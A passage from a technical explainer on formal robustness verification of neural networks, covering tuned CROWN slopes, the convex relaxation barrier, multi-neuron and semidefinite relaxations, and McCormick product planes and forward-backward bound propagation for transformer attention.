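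The gains depend heavily on the network. They were small on shallow ReLU networks (6 to 7% in the table) but reached 31% with 20 layers. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the linear program was too slow to run. Tuning enlarged the $\ell_\infty$ radius by 1 to 9% with ReLU and by 18 to 38% with sigmoid, but one $\ell_2$ radius on a ReLU network was 0.6% smaller than CROWN's.

### How tuned slopes relate to the linear program

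It is no accident that the best slope and the linear program both gave 0.25 in the example. Multiply the constraint $y \ge z$ by $\alpha$ and the constraint $y \ge 0$ by $1 - \alpha$, then add them:

$$y \;\ge\; \alpha z + (1 - \alpha)\cdot 0 \;=\; \alpha z.$$

Every sloped line is thus a weighted average of the triangle's two lower edges. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that some weighting of the constraints proves the program's exact minimum, and here that weighting is $\alpha = 0.5$. Xu and colleagues use the general result, which they credit to Salman and colleagues, that the best possible slopes give the same bound as the linear program if the intermediate bounds are fixed.

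Lyu and colleagues proved that, with untuned slopes, CROWN already computes the optimum of a linear program restricted to CROWN's one lower and one upper line per neuron. A solver's extra precision therefore comes entirely from the second lower edge, and tuning $\alpha$ recovers it.

α-CROWN can also beat a linear program, if that program takes its intermediate bounds from a fixed rule. To see how, feed the output of the running example into another ReLU:

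$$h(x) = x + 1.8 - \mathrm{ReLU}(f(x)), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The true minimum of $h$ is 0.05, at $x = -1$. The area rule puts $f$ between −0.25 and 1.25, so the new neuron looks unstable. Its output has a negative coefficient in $h$, so the lower bound on $h$ uses the upper line, $\mathrm{ReLU}(f) \le \tfrac56(f + 0.25)$. At $x = -1$, where $f = 0.75$, this line gives 0.833 instead of the true output of 0.75, which lowers the bound on $h$ to −0.033. A linear program built on the same limits also returns −0.033, because its triangle relaxation has the same upper edge.

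Tuning can change the limits themselves. Two gradient steps raised the lower bound on $f$ to 0.15, which proves that the new neuron is always active. Its output is then exactly $f$, so the chord is no longer needed, and the bound on $h$ becomes 0.05, the true minimum.

α-CROWN makes such improvements automatically, because the intermediate bounds also depend on slopes in earlier layers and the gradient of $L$ passes through them. A linear program cannot do the same in one go. With $l$ and $u$ as variables, the chord's formula, which divides by $u - l$, is no longer linear. In one run that Xu and colleagues plot, the linear program began well ahead of the untuned bound, and the tuned bound soon overtook it. A new linear program built on the tuned limits was only slightly tighter still.

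### The convex relaxation barrier

This improvement is over a linear program with loose limits. If a solver also computes the limits of every hidden neuron, as in the 11-day calculation, no method that relaxes each neuron separately, using only the limits of that neuron's input, can do better on a ReLU network. This includes CROWN and α-CROWN. The reason is that the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains a ReLU's graph over a given range, and a narrower range gives a smaller triangle inside the larger one.

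Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Some verifiers start from the dual of the original problem, with the true activation functions in place, and so never relax anything explicitly. Salman and colleagues proved that these verifiers face the same barrier for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other operations, because the best bound from this dual equals the best bound from the layer-by-layer relaxation.

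They then measured how far existing methods are from this barrier, using a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. One set of experiments bounded the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unperturbed or after some allowed perturbation. On a normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and $\epsilon = 0.02$, an exact solver with a one-hour limit placed this error between 10.2% and 13.5%. A fast rule-based method could prove only that it was at most 35.1%. The full linear program lowered this bound to 26.4%, so even the best neuron-by-neuron relaxation failed to verify at least 12.9% of the images despite the network being robust on them.

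The gap was much smaller for a network of the same size that Salman and colleagues trained to make the fast method's bounds tight. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the exact robust error was 14.5%, and the proven upper bounds on it were 17.2% with the full linear program and 18.3% with the fast method. The difference between the two bounds is only 1.1 percentage points, so optimisation can gain little on such a network.

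A second set of experiments measured certified radii on ten images per network. The average radius was 5 to 43% larger with the full linear program than with the fast method on MNIST networks, and 8 to 22% larger on CIFAR-10 networks. The 5% is the smallest difference the search could detect. On the MNIST networks without such training, the smallest perturbation found by an attack was still typically 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. The attack may have missed smaller perturbations, which would explain part of that gap, but the exact solver's results show that the relaxation causes much of it.

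These percentages are close to the most that tuning can add on those networks. They are probably larger than the gain over CROWN, because the fast method gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin, and CROWN's bounds are usually tighter.

### Relaxing several neurons together

A network with two inputs shows what neuron-by-neuron relaxation misses. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let the margin be

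$$h = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The two ReLUs cannot both output 2 at once, because the first does so only when $x_2 = 1$ and the second only when $x_2 = -1$. Their sum never exceeds 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. Each input $z_i$ ranges over $[-2, 2]$, so its chord is $y_i \le (z_i + 2)/2$. Adding the two chords gives $y_1 + y_2 \le x_1 + 2$, which can be as large as 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. Tuning cannot remove this false alarm, because the bound uses the upper line for both outputs, which has no adjustable slope, and the intermediate bounds are already exact.

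*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a way past the barrier that still handles one neuron at a time. It treats a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU as a single function of all the values that enter the neuron. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \le 1 + x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$ both hold over the whole square, and the two bounds add up to exactly 2. A method that uses only the range of the weighted sum cannot derive either bound.

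Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, relax small groups of neurons jointly. Their verifier works in five steps.

1. Use a fast method such as DeepPoly to bound the inputs of each group, usually three neurons. The bounds cover sums and differences of inputs as well as single ones, which makes 26 constraints for three neurons.
2. Split the resulting region by the sign of each input. Every ReLU is linear on each piece.
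3. Compute a convex region that contains all the pieces together.
4. Repeat this for many overlapping groups.
5. Add all the constraints to a linear program and solve it.

For the two neurons above, the inputs sum to $2x_1$, which is at most 2. The outputs add up to at most 2 where both inputs are positive, and also where only one is, because its output alone is at most 2. The constraint $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$ holds on every piece, so it also holds in the joint region, and the margin's exact lower bound follows.

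The third step is the difficult one. Computing the smallest convex region exactly takes several minutes for each group of four ReLUs. PRIMA approximates this region in less than 50 milliseconds, so it can handle many groups.

On a normally trained MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, at $\epsilon = 0.026$, PRIMA verified 51% of 1,000 test images, the method from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* verified 43%, and fast methods like DeepPoly verified about 16%. PRIMA took about 160 seconds per image. The joint constraints account for only part of its lead, because on fully connected networks Müller and colleagues also tighten the intermediate bounds with linear programs and, in the second ReLU layer, with an exact encoding.

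PRIMA was also tested on a steering network with more than 100,000 neurons. When each pixel could change by 2/255, the range of steering angles that the verifier could not exclude narrowed from 19.6° with GPUPoly to 16.5° with PRIMA. At half that pixel change, the improvement was slight, and PRIMA took 130 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 seconds for GPUPoly.

Relaxing only some neurons jointly is a compromise that takes less computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use tunable single-neuron bounds for most of the network and generate joint bounds only for a small subset. They choose the subset with the scoring rules that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases, since those rules are already designed to identify neurons whose relaxation is too loose. Added to Marabou, an existing verifier, the method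 solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks and cut running time by 17%. Better bounds can thus save more time than they take to compute, at least in a verifier that would otherwise have to split more cases.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxation accounts for the relations between neurons jointly. It starts from an exact quadratic description of a ReLU: $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y - z) = 0$. The last condition makes $y$ equal to either 0 or $z$. The verifier then replaces every product of two variables with an entry of a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. This makes the problem convex. The matrix also has entries for pairs of neurons in the same layer, so the relaxation can capture interactions that the triangle relaxation does not capture.

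Salman and colleagues point out that the linear program is tighter than the semidefinite method in some cases, such as when a layer has only one neuron, and that it was unclear how to extend the semidefinite method beyond ReLU. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since the number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of neurons. Müller and colleagues report that SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier designed to scale better, takes many hours per image.

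### Gains on sigmoid and tanh networks

Shi and colleagues directly compare fixed rules, tuned lines and joint relaxation on networks with smooth activations. The table shows how many of the first 100 MNIST test images each method verified. "Tuned" is the optimised version of CROWN without splitting into cases. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can verify more.

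| Network | CROWN | DeepPoly | PRIMA | Tuned | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 53 | 30 | 53 | 62 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 63 | 43 | 73 | 81 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 49 | 38 | 56 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 65 | 30 | 51 | 84 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 18 | 38 | 61 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | 24 | 39 | 68 | 72 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 44 | 18 | 52 | 58 | 96 |
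| Tanh, convolutional | 55 | 16 | 30 | 69 | 98 |

The largest gains are on the two six-layer tanh networks. On the one with 100 neurons per layer, plain CROWN verified 18 images and the tuned version verified 65. Part of this gain is due to CROWN's poor starting rule, since DeepPoly, which uses different lines for tanh, verified 38 images on the same network without any optimisation. But on the nine-layer tanh network, DeepPoly verified 18 images and CROWN verified 44, so neither rule is consistently better. Compared with the better rule on each network, tuning added between 9 and 33 images.

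DeepPoly beats CROWN on the six-layer tanh networks, even though CROWN's upper line lies much closer to tanh on $[-1, 1]$. Wide intermediate ranges may explain why CROWN does so badly on these networks. On wide ranges, its upper line rises well above 1, tanh's upper limit, while DeepPoly's stays below 1. A tuned method can adjust its lines to the network, so it depends less on its starting rule.

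Tuning also verified more images than PRIMA on all eight networks, although it relaxes each neuron separately and PRIMA does not. A method subject to the barrier can evidently outperform one that is not, if it gets closer to its own limit. PRIMA started from DeepPoly's bounds, which were weak on several of these networks. It was also slow, taking 72.5 seconds per image on the tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, compared with 0.3 for DeepPoly.

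Tuning helps much less with some activations. Shi and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks and tested each on up to 100 images that plain CROWN had failed to verify and for which an attack had found no counterexample. Tuning alone verified 27 to 44 of them with GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and 16 to 43 with sigmoid, but only 2 to 4 with sine.

### What tuning costs

One iteration takes about as long as one bound propagation plus a gradient computation of similar size. Xu and colleagues use 100 iterations for the first bound on a query, so a full search takes on the order of a hundred times as long as a rule-based method. On a graphics processor, it is still 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program. Easy queries take less time because the search can stop as soon as $L$ is positive.

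Each iteration of the search needs only one backward pass from the output if the verifier keeps the intermediate bounds fixed, but must recompute the bounds of every hidden neuron if it tunes them too. Using a separate set of slopes for each hidden neuron's bounds, as Fastened CROWN does, also multiplies the number of slopes to tune. A network with 3,000 unstable neurons has 3,000 slopes for the final bound, but could have several million for all the intermediate bounds.

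Tuned slopes are also specific to one property. Suppose that the running example has a second rival class, whose margin is

$$f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5x + 0.5) - 0.3x.$$

The true minimum of $f_2$ is 0.1, and a slope of 0.2 proves this. The slope of 0.5, which was optimal for $f$, gives a bound on $f_2$ of $0.25 - 0.45 = -0.2$. This bound is sound, but it is negative even though $f_2$ is always positive, so the verifier has to search for another slope. A ten-class problem therefore needs up to nine searches per image, which a graphics processor can run in parallel if it has enough memory. A rule-based method reuses the same hidden-layer relaxations for all nine comparisons.

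## Why is a dot product harder to bound than an activation function?

In the networks considered so far, every multiplication is by a fixed weight, so only the activation functions need relaxing. A transformer's attention layers also multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input.

### The attention layer

A transformer takes a sequence of $n$ tokens, such as words or image patches, and represents each as a vector called its embedding. In a typical robustness query on text, the embedding of one word may vary within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ while the other embeddings stay fixed.

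Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the embeddings. An attention layer first multiplies $X$ by three matrices of trained weights:

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V.$$

Row $i$ of these matrices holds the query, the key and the value of token $i$. All three are linear in $X$, so this step loses no precision. The layer then computes a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of their length $d$:

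$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{h=1}^{d} Q_{ih}K_{jh}.$$

The softmax function turns the scores of each token into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token $i$ is the average of all the values under these weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r} e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}V_j.$$

In matrix form, the layer computes $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\mathsf T}/\sqrt d)\,V$. Transformers usually run several such computations, called heads, in parallel and pass the results to an ordinary ReLU network that processes each token separately.

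One uncertain quantity multiplies another in two places:

- in the scores, where entries of queries multiply entries of keys;
- in the output, where attention weights multiply values.

The softmax also divides one uncertain quantity by another. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which presents the first verifier for this architecture, treats the division as multiplication by a reciprocal, so it also becomes a product of two uncertain quantities.

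These products far outnumber the activation functions. The models in that paper have 512 ReLUs per token and attention layers of width 256. For a sentence of 32 tokens, each layer computes $32 \times 32 \times 256 = 262{,}144$ products for the scores and the same number for the outputs, compared with 16,384 ReLUs.

Not all of these products need relaxing. If only one word changes, the first layer has only one uncertain query and one uncertain key, both belonging to that word. Only the word's attention score with itself therefore multiplies uncertain factors together, in 256 products. The word's uncertain value also enters all 32 outputs, each time with an uncertain weight, which adds 8,192 products. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that a change to one token affects every position from the second layer on.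 From there, nearly all of the half-million products per layer have two uncertain factors.

### A saddle instead of a bent line

ReLU is convex, which makes its linear bounds easy to find, but the graph of $xy$ is a saddle. It curves upward along $x = y$, where the product is $x^2$, and downward along $x = -y$, where it is $-x^2$. A plane that touches the surface at a point inside the range therefore cuts through it, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

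A dot product is harder to bound partly because more of it needs relaxing. Each product in the sum is nonlinear unless one of its factors is constant, whereas a ReLU is nonlinear only if it is unstable, meaning its input can be either positive or negative. Relaxing a product also requires choosing both a lower and an upper linear bound, while for an unstable ReLU only the lower bound has to be chosen.

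Linear programming does not avoid the difficulty, because a linear program cannot contain the constraint $z = xy$. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) mentions these multiplications as a part of attention that is not straightforward to express in a convex problem. Each product needs its own linear bounds before a linear program can include it.

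### The product planes

Suppose that $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. Then $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying it out gives

$$(x - l_x)(y - l_y) = xy - (l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y) \ge 0,$$

so the plane in brackets is a lower bound on $xy$. The distances to the upper limits, $u_x - x$ and $u_y - y$, are not negative either. Each way of pairing a distance in $x$ with a distance in $y$ gives one plane:

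| Product of distances | Bound on $xy$ |
|---|---|
| $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ | $xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$ |
| $(u_x - x)(u_y - y)$ | $xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$ |
| $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ | $xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$ |
| $(u_x - x)(y - l_y)$ | $xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$ |

The product of distances also equals the gap between the plane and $xy$, so the table gives both the proof of soundness and the size of the error.

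McCormick published these planes in 1976 for general optimisation problems. The region they enclose is the convex hull of the product's graph over a rectangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph (*On the convexification of a bilinearly constrained set with a common variable*, 2026). They are the product's equivalent of the ReLU triangle. Shi, Zhang and colleagues derived the same planes by looking for the lower plane with the least volume between it and the surface. They also showed that a plane is sound everywhere on the rectangle if it is sound at the four corners.

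For a numerical example, let a query entry $q$ lie in $[-1, 2]$ and a key entry $k$ in $[0, 3]$. The lower planes are $-k$ and $3q + 2k - 6$, and the upper planes are $3q - k + 3$ and $2k$. The lower planes compare with the product at the corners as follows:

| $(q, k)$ | $qk$ | $-k$ | $3q + 2k - 6$ | Even mixture, $1.5q + 0.5k - 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | −9 | −4.5 |
| $(-1, 3)$ | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
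| $(2, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(2, 3)$ | 6 | −3 | 6 | 1.5 |

Each of the two planes is exact at three corners and off by 9 at the remaining one. The last column is their average, which is sound because the average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound. The same holds for any mixture with weights $1 - \lambda$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.

### Why the average gap cannot choose a plane

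The area rule for ReLU picks the lower line with the smallest mean gap. For products, all the candidates have the same mean gap, so the analogous rule cannot choose between them.

If every point of the rectangle counts equally, the average of $x - l_x$ is half the width of the first interval, and the average of $y - l_y$ is half the width of the second. The mean gap of the plane $l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$ is therefore

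$$\frac{(u_x - l_x)(u_y - l_y)}{4},$$

and the same calculation with $u_x - x$ and $u_y - y$ gives the same value for the other lower plane. In the example it is $3 \times 3/4 = 2.25$. Shi, Zhang and colleagues noticed this tie between the two planes and simply adopted the first. Huang and colleagues observed that it extends to every mixture, since the mean gap of a mixture is the corresponding mixture of the mean gaps.

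The largest error depends on how the two planes are mixed. If $3q + 2k - 6$ has weight $\lambda$, the mixture is off by $9\lambda$ at one corner and by $9(1-\lambda)$ at the opposite one. The largest error is therefore 9 for either plane alone and 4.5 for an even mixture.

Liu and colleagues connect the problem to ReLU directly. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two lower planes, the higher of them at each point is

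$$\max(P_1, P_2) = P_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(P_2 - P_1).$$

Replacing this ReLU with a line of slope $\alpha$ gives the mixture with weight $\alpha$ on $P_2$. Over the rectangle, the range of $P_2 - P_1$ is always symmetric around zero, from minus the product of the two widths to plus that product. In the example, $P_2 - P_1 = 3q + 3k - 6$, which runs from −9 to 9. A symmetric range is the only case in which the area rule gives every slope the same area, so the rule can prefer one plane only if it uses limits for $P_2 - P_1$ other than those the rectangle implies.

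As with ReLU, the best choice depends on how the rest of the network uses the product. The next table shows the lower bounds obtained from three planes for two margins, if $q$ and $k$ vary independently.

| Lower plane | Mean gap | Worst gap | Bound on $qk$ | Bound on $qk - 1.5q - 0.5k + 3.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-k$ | 2.25 | 9 | −3 | −4 |
| Even mixture | 2.25 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| $3q + 2k - 6$ | 2.25 | 9 | −9 | −4 |
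| True minimum | | | −3 | 0.5 |

For the product alone, $-k$ is exact and the even mixture is too low. But the even mixture is exact for the other margin, where both original planes produce false alarms. So a rule that minimises the worst gap would not be reliable either.

Shi, Jin and colleagues argue for making the mixture adjustable because the planes from 2020 are optimal for the single multiplication but not for the final bound. Huang and colleagues add that the error that matters is at the input where the true margin is smallest, and a verifier cannot identify that input in advance. Even a small error there is not enough for a proof, as the area rule's false alarm on ReLU showed.

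### The limit of a single plane

Mixtures of two planes have only one free parameter for the lower bound on the product and one for the upper bound. At least on the rectangle, no other plane can improve on these mixtures, because for every sound lower plane $P$, some mixture of $P_1$ and $P_2$ is at least as high as $P$ at every point. The following proof is not taken from a published source.

1. Cut the rectangle into two triangles along the diagonal from $(l_x, u_y)$ to $(u_x, l_y)$. On the triangle that contains $(l_x, l_y)$, the plane $P_1$ equals $xy$ at all three corners. Since $P$ is sound, it is no higher than $xy$ there, so it is no higher than $P_1$ at the corners and hence anywhere in the triangle. In the same way, $P$ is no higher than $P_2$ on the other triangle.
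2. Now imagine a game in which one player picks the weight $\lambda$ and an opponent picks a point of the rectangle. The first player's score is the height of the mixture above $P$ at that point. If the opponent has to move first, the player can answer with whichever of $P_1$ and $P_2$ is higher there, and by step 1 the score is at least zero.
3. The score is linear in $\lambda$ for a fixed point, and linear in the point for a fixed $\lambda$. Under these conditions von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the order of moves makes no difference. So the player also has a weight that scores at least zero when the opponent moves second, which means that this one mixture is nowhere below $P$.

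The same argument with the signs reversed covers the upper planes.

Huang and colleagues' other family of bounds starts from a curved lower bound on $xy$, a convex quadratic function whose mean gap is one third smaller than that of the planes. Every plane tangent to this function is a sound lower bound on the product. The tangent plane at the centre of the rectangle is the even mixture. In the example, the tangent plane at $q = 1$, $k = 2$ is $2.5q + 1.5k - 5.5$. The mixture with weight $5/6$ on $3q + 2k - 6$ is $2.5q + 1.5k - 5$, which has the same slopes and is higher by 0.5 everywhere.

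Keeping both lower planes and taking the higher one at each point would give a closer fit than any single plane, reducing the mean gap in the example from 2.25 to 0.75. But backward propagation cannot keep both, for the same reason that it cannot keep two lower lines per ReLU.

This restriction does not loosen the bound in the simplest setting, where the margin is a weighted sum of products whose factors are linear in the input. The minimax argument applies here too, and shows that the best mixtures prove the same bound as both planes together, so tuning the mixtures gives the tightest bound that the rectangles allow.

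The guarantee is weaker in deeper layers, because backward propagation replaces $q$ and $k$ with their own linear bounds. These bounds can take values outside the rectangle, and a plane that is higher on the rectangle is not necessarily higher outside it.

### Factors that depend on the same input

The rectangle itself is often too large. It contains every combination of $x$ and $y$ within their limits, including combinations that no input produces.

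The extreme case is a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$ that both equal $x$, where $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. The true product is $x^2$, which lies in $[0, 1]$. The rectangle also contains the point $q = 1$, $k = -1$, so the four corner products give $[-1, 1]$. The planes do no better on the lower side. Substituting $x$ for both factors turns the lower planes into $-2x - 1$ and $2x - 1$, which both equal −1 at $x = 0$, as does every mixture of them. The upper planes both become the constant 1, which is exact. Tuning cannot remove the error on the lower side, because the information that $q$ and $k$ are equal was lost before the planes were built.

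A plane built only for the values of $q$ and $k$ that can occur together could give a tighter bound. If $q$ always equals $k$, the constant 0 is a sound lower bound on their product, although it fails on the full rectangle. *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes* (2023) describes the same weakness in network-flow optimisation, where McCormick's planes give the convex hull over a box but often give poor bounds once further constraints link the variables.

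This is common in attention. When a single word changes, the only first-layer scores with two uncertain factors are that word's scores with itself, so both factors come from the same embedding. They are usually different linear functions of it, which makes the loss smaller than in the extreme case but rarely removes it. Even two separate coordinates of an embedding are not independent under the $\ell_2$ norm. If $q$ and $k$ are two coordinates with $q^2 + k^2 \le 1$, their product lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but the rectangle again allows −1 to 1.

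Multiplying attention weights by values has the same problem, because a token's embedding determines both its value and, through its key, how much weight it receives. The weights that each token assigns also add up to 1, but bounding each weight with a separate interval loses this constraint. If two tokens both have the value 5 and each weight lies in $[0.2, 0.8]$, the output is always 5, but interval arithmetic gives $[2, 8]$.

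### Scores that share entries

A score is a sum of products, and the verifier usually bounds each product separately. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, Dey and colleagues, 2015) determines when this loses precision. The variables can be drawn as points, with a line joining any two that are multiplied. If the lines form no closed loop, bounding the products one by one gives the exact convex hull of their weighted sum over a box, whatever the coefficients.

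A single score passes this test because each entry of the query is multiplied only by the matching entry of the key. All the scores of one token together also pass, because each entry of its query is the centre of a star. If the entries could vary independently, the separate planes would lose no precision in either case.

Loops appear as soon as two queries meet two keys. The margin depends on many scores at once, and after the verifier has relaxed the softmax, its bound contains a weighted sum of them with coefficients of both signs. With a loop, Boland and colleagues show, the separate planes are exact only if the loop has an even number of positive and an even number of negative coefficients. The smallest failure has three positive and one negative:

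$$q_1k_1 + q_1k_2 + q_2k_1 - q_2k_2 = q_1(k_1 + k_2) + q_2(k_1 - k_2).$$

If all four variables lie in $[-1, 1]$, this sum lies between −2 and 2, because $|k_1 + k_2| + |k_1 - k_2|$ never exceeds 2. Bounding the four products separately gives a range of −4 to 4, even with the best planes for each product.

The factor can grow with the number of variables. Boland and colleagues study $n$ variables in which every pair is multiplied, with random signs. They prove that, for large $n$, the gap left by the separate planes at the centre of the box is almost always at least $\sqrt n/4$ times the unavoidable gap. They also prove that this factor never exceeds $600\sqrt n$.

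Queries multiply only keys, so this theorem does not apply directly to attention, but a variant of the explicit construction does. Suppose we take one entry from each of 64 queries and 64 keys, all in $[-1, 1]$, and set the signs of the products using a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The sum of the 4,096 products cannot exceed 512, but bounding each product separately gives a limit of 4,096, eight times as much. These are worst cases, and nothing suggests that trained transformers produce such sign patterns, but they show that the loss from sharing can grow without limit as sequences get longer.

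The verifier loses more precision if it passes the softmax only an interval for each score. Suppose a query entry $q$ in $[-1, 1]$ is multiplied by two fixed keys, 1 and −1. The scores are $q$ and $-q$, so they can never both be 1, but their separate intervals allow this. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves a limit for this step that resembles the one for planes. A lower bound computed from separate score intervals cannot be tighter than the exact minimum over the box they form. A tighter bound has to use relations among the scores, or between scores and values.

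### How the errors grow with depth

The gap of a product plane is proportional to the product of the widths of $q$ and $k$. This is an advantage in the first layer, where both widths are proportional to $\epsilon$. Halving the perturbation there divides the gap by four, but only halves the gap of a ReLU whose range is centred on zero.

In later layers, errors from earlier layers widen the ranges of both factors, which loosens the verifier's bounds on their product. If those errors have doubled both ranges, the gap is four times what it would be with exact ranges, compared with twice for an unstable ReLU whose input range has doubled.

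The squaring example shows how one error causes the next. Let $s = x \cdot x$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, and let a later layer compute $s \cdot s$. The verifier uses the range $[-1, 1]$ for $s$, although the true range is $[0, 1]$. It therefore obtains $[-1, 1]$ for $s \cdot s$ as well, with a mean gap of 1 for the planes. With the true range of $s$, the corner products would give the exact range $[0, 1]$ for $s \cdot s$, and the mean gap of the planes would be 0.25.

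An attention layer contains two such multiplications, with the softmax between them, and the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the outputs. Both factors of every later product therefore carry the accumulated error. The number of affected products also jumps after the first layer, because the perturbation has by then spread from one token to all of them.

The effect can be severe when no linear bounds limit it, as in plain interval propagation. On Shi, Zhang and colleagues' models for Yelp reviews, with one perturbed word, interval propagation certified an average radius of about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ with one layer, $2 \times 10^{-7}$ with two and $7 \times 10^{-10}$ with three. The deeper models showed no sign of being more fragile, since the average $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest replacement word that changed the prediction stayed between 1.0 and 1.1. Softmax and ReLU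 also contribute to the drop in certified radius, and the experiment does not separate their contribution from that of the products.

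## How are rule-based methods extended to transformers?

A rule-based verifier for transformers needs a formula for choosing bounding planes for every product and a computationally efficient way to carry linear bounds through attention, where each output depends on every token. Shi, Zhang et al. provided both in 2020 in the first transformer verifier, which later papers call CROWN-BaF (for "backward and forward"). It is still a standard baseline, and Huang et al. and Liu et al. both compared their 2026 methods with it.

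### One fixed plane per product

If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, CROWN-BaF always uses the same two product planes:

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Computing the planes takes a few arithmetic operations per product. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks used gradient descent to find its planes, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues considered too slow for attention.

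Both planes are exact along the edge $x = l_x$ and move apart as $x$ grows. In an attention score, $x$ is the query entry. For a query entry $q$ in $[-1, 2]$ and a key entry $k$ in $[0, 3]$, the planes are $-k$ and $3q - k + 3$. They coincide at $q = -1$ and are 9 apart at $q = 2$.

This preference for low query values is arbitrary. Negating one column of $W_Q$ and the matching column of $W_K$ changes the sign of both a query entry and the key entry it multiplies, so every score stays the same. But the rule then picks the other two planes, which are exact where the original query entry is largest. Two transformers that compute the same function can therefore receive different certified radii.

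### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

Attention also makes backward propagation computationally intensive. A transformer can be treated as $m$ sub-layers, each of which computes a vector for each of the $n$ positions in the sequence. A fully backward method expresses the values in each sub-layer in terms of those in every earlier sub-layer. Since attention connects every position to every other, the method needs a matrix of coefficients for each pair of sub-layers and each pair of positions, or on the order of $m^2n^2$ matrices.

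Forward propagation instead gives each value a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the perturbed embeddings, and computes the bounds on each operation's outputs from the bounds on its inputs. This takes only about $mn$ matrices, but the bounds are looser than with backward propagation. For example, suppose one layer outputs $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, the next computes $p = g + 1$ and $r = g$, and a third computes $p - r$, which is always 1.

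- Backward propagation substitutes the definitions of $p$ and $r$. The two copies of $g$ cancel, and the lower bound is exactly 1.
- Forward propagation has already replaced $g$ with two different lines, say 0 below and $(x+1)/2$ above. It therefore has $p \ge 1$ and $r \le (x+1)/2$, which gives $p - r \ge 1 - (x+1)/2$. This falls to 0 at $x = 1$.

CROWN-BaF combines the two directions:

1. Between attention layers, bound each value with a backward pass, but stop at the output of the nearest earlier attention layer.
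2. Replace each of those attention outputs with its stored linear bounds. These are already functions of the perturbed embeddings, so the pass jumps straight to the input.
3. At the next attention layer, take the linear bounds on the queries, keys and values, and propagate them forward through the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum.
4. Store the resulting bounds on the attention outputs, for use in later backward passes.

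Between attention layers, a transformer processes each position separately. The backward passes there don't relate one position to another, so they need about $m^2n$ matrices. The forward passes add about $mn$, so the total is still of order $m^2n$, which is a factor of $n$ smaller than the fully backward count. The saving is largest when few words can change, because the forward matrices get wider with each perturbed word.

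Shi, Zhang and colleagues compared the three schemes on small models, with hidden sizes cut by three quarters so that the fully backward version could run. The table gives average certified $\ell_2$ radii for one perturbed word and running times on one graphics processor. The models classify text as positive or negative, using restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and sentences from film reviews in SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank).

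| Scheme | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The combined scheme loses almost no precision on these models. It took 24 to 26.5 seconds across the three norms, while the fully backward scheme took 140 to 181 seconds.

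### Precision of the 2020 verifier

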